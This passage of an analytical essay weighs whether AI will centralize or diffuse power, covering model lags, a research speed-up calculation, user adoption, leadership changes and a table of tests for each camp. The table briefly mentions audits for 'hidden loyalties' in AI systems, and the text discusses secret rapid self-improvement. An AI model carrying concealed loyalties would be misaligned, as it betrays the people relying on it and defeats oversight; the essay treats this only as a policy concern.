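Sacks takes the small gap between models as evidence of a balance of power, while Kapoor and Narayanan take it as evidence that restrictions can't last. Karpathy told No Priors that open models were perhaps six to eight months behind and called this a fairly good balance, because the whole industry could share a capable model that was not quite the best. Epoch AI's average gap for early 2026 is four months, but none of these arguments depends on the difference.

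The camps differ on what a few months will be worth once AI does the research. Suppose a leader automates its research and a follower does the same L months later. If automation makes progress S times as fast, then when the follower gets there

leader's advantage = L × S

measured in months of progress at the old speed. With a lag of four months and a tenfold speed-up, the leader is 40 months of ordinary progress ahead. The lag is still four months on the calendar, so both camps could go on quoting the same figure while the gap in ability grew tenfold.

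How large S can be depends on what automation cannot speed up. If a fraction b of the work has to go at its old pace, for example because it waits for data from the real world, and AI does the rest s times as fast, then

S = 1 / (b + (1 − b) / s)

If automation makes the work it can do 100 times as fast (s = 100) but a fifth of the work resists automation, overall progress is 4.8 times as fast, and a four-month lead equals 19 months of progress at the original pace. If only a fiftieth resists, progress is almost 34 times as fast, and the same lead equals more than eleven years.

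These numbers are invented, but they show where the two camps disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor expect b to be large because AI has to learn from use in the world. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* is a November 2025 joint statement in Asterisk by Kapoor, Narayanan and three people who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly becomes superhuman. The *AI 2027* group expects progress to accelerate dramatically when AI fully automates AI research. Both groups agree that automating only part of the research would shift the bottleneck elsewhere and speed up progress modestly.

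The calculation also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader's new methods. In practice, ideas leak and developers train models on other models' answers, which favours the diffusion camp. Davidson's 2026 essay on scale-dependent algorithms supports the other camp by pointing out that some methods help a developer with few chips much less than one with many.

### A billion users

ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users when Karpathy wrote his essay and 1.2 billion by September 2026. He treats such numbers as a sign that ordinary people are gaining power. The sharpest criticism of this view comes from Narayanan and Kapoor, who belong to the diffusion camp themselves. They insist that "deployment is not diffusion" and that what matters is how long people use AI and for what. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they report that almost a year after ChatGPT gained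 "thinking" models, which reason before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day.

They also reject a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, far faster than Facebook or Netflix. Social networks grow slowly at first because they are of little use until a user's friends join, and Netflix required a subscription. Two months is also too short for anyone to have reorganised their work.

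Their criticism counts against both camps, because if most use is shallow, chatbots have not yet given users much power or given the companies that run them much hold over users. By the time they wrote, use was already deepening for at least some people, since generative AI's share of American working hours had risen from 4.1% to 5.7% in the nine months to August 2025.

The centralization camp mainly replies that users don't control closed models. A person who relies on one can lose it overnight, as Claude Fable 5's users did in June 2026. The diffusion camp can answer that those users had other chatbots available and that most chatbot users could switch. Drago and Laine consider neither point decisive, because people could have excellent AI tools and still lose their bargaining power, which comes from employers and governments needing their work. On this question, the diffusion camp looks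 at what people can do with AI, while the centralization camp looks at what they could refuse to do or stop others from doing.

### Changes of leader

Sacks argued that companies should not be able to keep overtaking one another if one had achieved a rapid take-off. This is right about 2025, but it is much weaker evidence about later years, because many people who expect a take-off expect it only after AI automates research. The *AI 2027* team agrees in the joint statement that AI will be a normal technology until it can do virtually everything people can.

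A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose someone thinks a future take-off is as likely as not. If believers in a take-off would have expected leaders to change by 2025 with a probability of 80%, and sceptics with 95%, then seeing the leaders change lowers the chance of a take-off to

0.80 / (0.80 + 0.95) = 46%

If believers had given such changes only a 10% chance, the result would be below 10%. Sacks's evidence therefore counts heavily against the view that a take-off had already begun, but hardly at all against the view of Davidson and colleagues.

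The camps also measure different things here. Between March 2023 and August 2026, the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index moved only among three companies. The diffusion camp emphasizes that none of them could hold the lead, while the centralization camp emphasizes that no other company could displace them. The consumer chatbot market can be read in the same two ways. StationLM's *OpenAI's Code Red, Sacks vs New York Times, New Poverty Line?* (2025), a summary of a December 2025 episode of the podcast Sacks co-hosts, describes ChatGPT's falling share as a shift from monopoly to a fragmented market. In October 2026, however, the market's concentration by web visits was still more than twice the US threshold for high concentration.

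History doesn't settle the disagreement either. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) notes that Google overtook search companies that had seemed well established. Google then dominated search for two decades, so the example shows both that early leaders can fall and that a later one can last.

Karpathy has become less comfortable about the frontier. In the March 2026 interview he said it had been "even further centralizing recently", because some of the front-runners had dropped out of the top tier. He wished there were more laboratories and more people in the room when they made decisions, and he said centralization had worked very poorly in politics and economics. Two months later he joined Anthropic, one of the two leaders (Axios, *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, 2026). According to an announcement quoted in the forum thread *I've joined Anthropic* (dmarcos,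 2026), his new team would use Claude to speed up the research behind Claude's training.

### What would change their minds

Members of the diffusion camp have been fairly open about what would prove them wrong. The last three rows give tests that the others' arguments imply.

| Writer | What would count against the view | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy | Money can buy a dramatically better ChatGPT | Partly met |
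| Sacks | The market shrinks to a few players after the investment boom | Open |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI that matches top humans at nearly everything arrives within a decade | Open until 2035 |
| Buterin | Legal liability proves too weak to control AI risks | Open |
| Davidson and colleagues (implied) | Several independent groups always have the strongest systems, and thorough audits find no hidden loyalties | Not met |
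| Drago and Laine (implied) | People keep their economic value after AI can do most work | Cannot be tested yet |
| Kulveit and colleagues (implied) | People keep their influence while AI takes over more tasks | Too early to judge |

Karpathy set his test in 2025, when he wrote that Bill Gates used the same GPT-4o as everyone else. He warned that large organisations might one day buy more intelligence, and that children of rich families might have far better AI tutors than others. Much of this has begun. Paying users get stronger models and higher limits, and in April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners a model that the public could not use. Karpathy described programmers who run many agents at once and feel uneasy when part of their subscription goes unused. In March he still thought the industry had ended up in a good position by accident, so he evidently did not regard his condition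 as fully met.

Sacks wrote that the situation "could change", possibly through consolidation after the investment boom. The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 makes such consolidation more likely. By August 2026 he was more worried about regulation. Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026) reports his argument that requiring approval before release would protect established companies from competitors.

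Narayanan and Kapoor's theory allows capabilities to advance quickly, so they don't accept a single impressive or disappointing model as a test of it. They say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. In the joint statement, they accept that their view will have failed if AI as capable as the best humans across the board is developed and deployed within ten years. The three *AI 2027* authors' median dates for such AI ranged from 2030 to 2035, so the disagreement could be settled fairly soon.

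Buterin's condition comes from his January 2025 essay on defensive technology. If liability rules were not enough, he would favour having a way to cut the world's available compute by at least 90% for a year or two at a critical moment. That would be a lot of central control for an advocate of openness to support, although he meant it to be temporary.

The implied tests are harder to use because several can be run only after the feared change has happened. In the Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), Drago discusses earlier economic warning signs and the possibility that tacit knowledge, know-how that workers never write down, will slow automation. If this knowledge proves hard for AI to acquire, people will keep some bargaining power for longer than his theory suggests.

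Narayanan and Kapoor agree with *AI 2027* that rapid improvements made in secret would be dangerous, whichever side is right about how far such improvements could go. Both sides call for developers to tell the public quickly about new capabilities, safety incidents and the rules they try to build into their models. Without that information, outsiders can measure the lag between released models but can't tell whether the leading developer's unreleased models are much further ahead.
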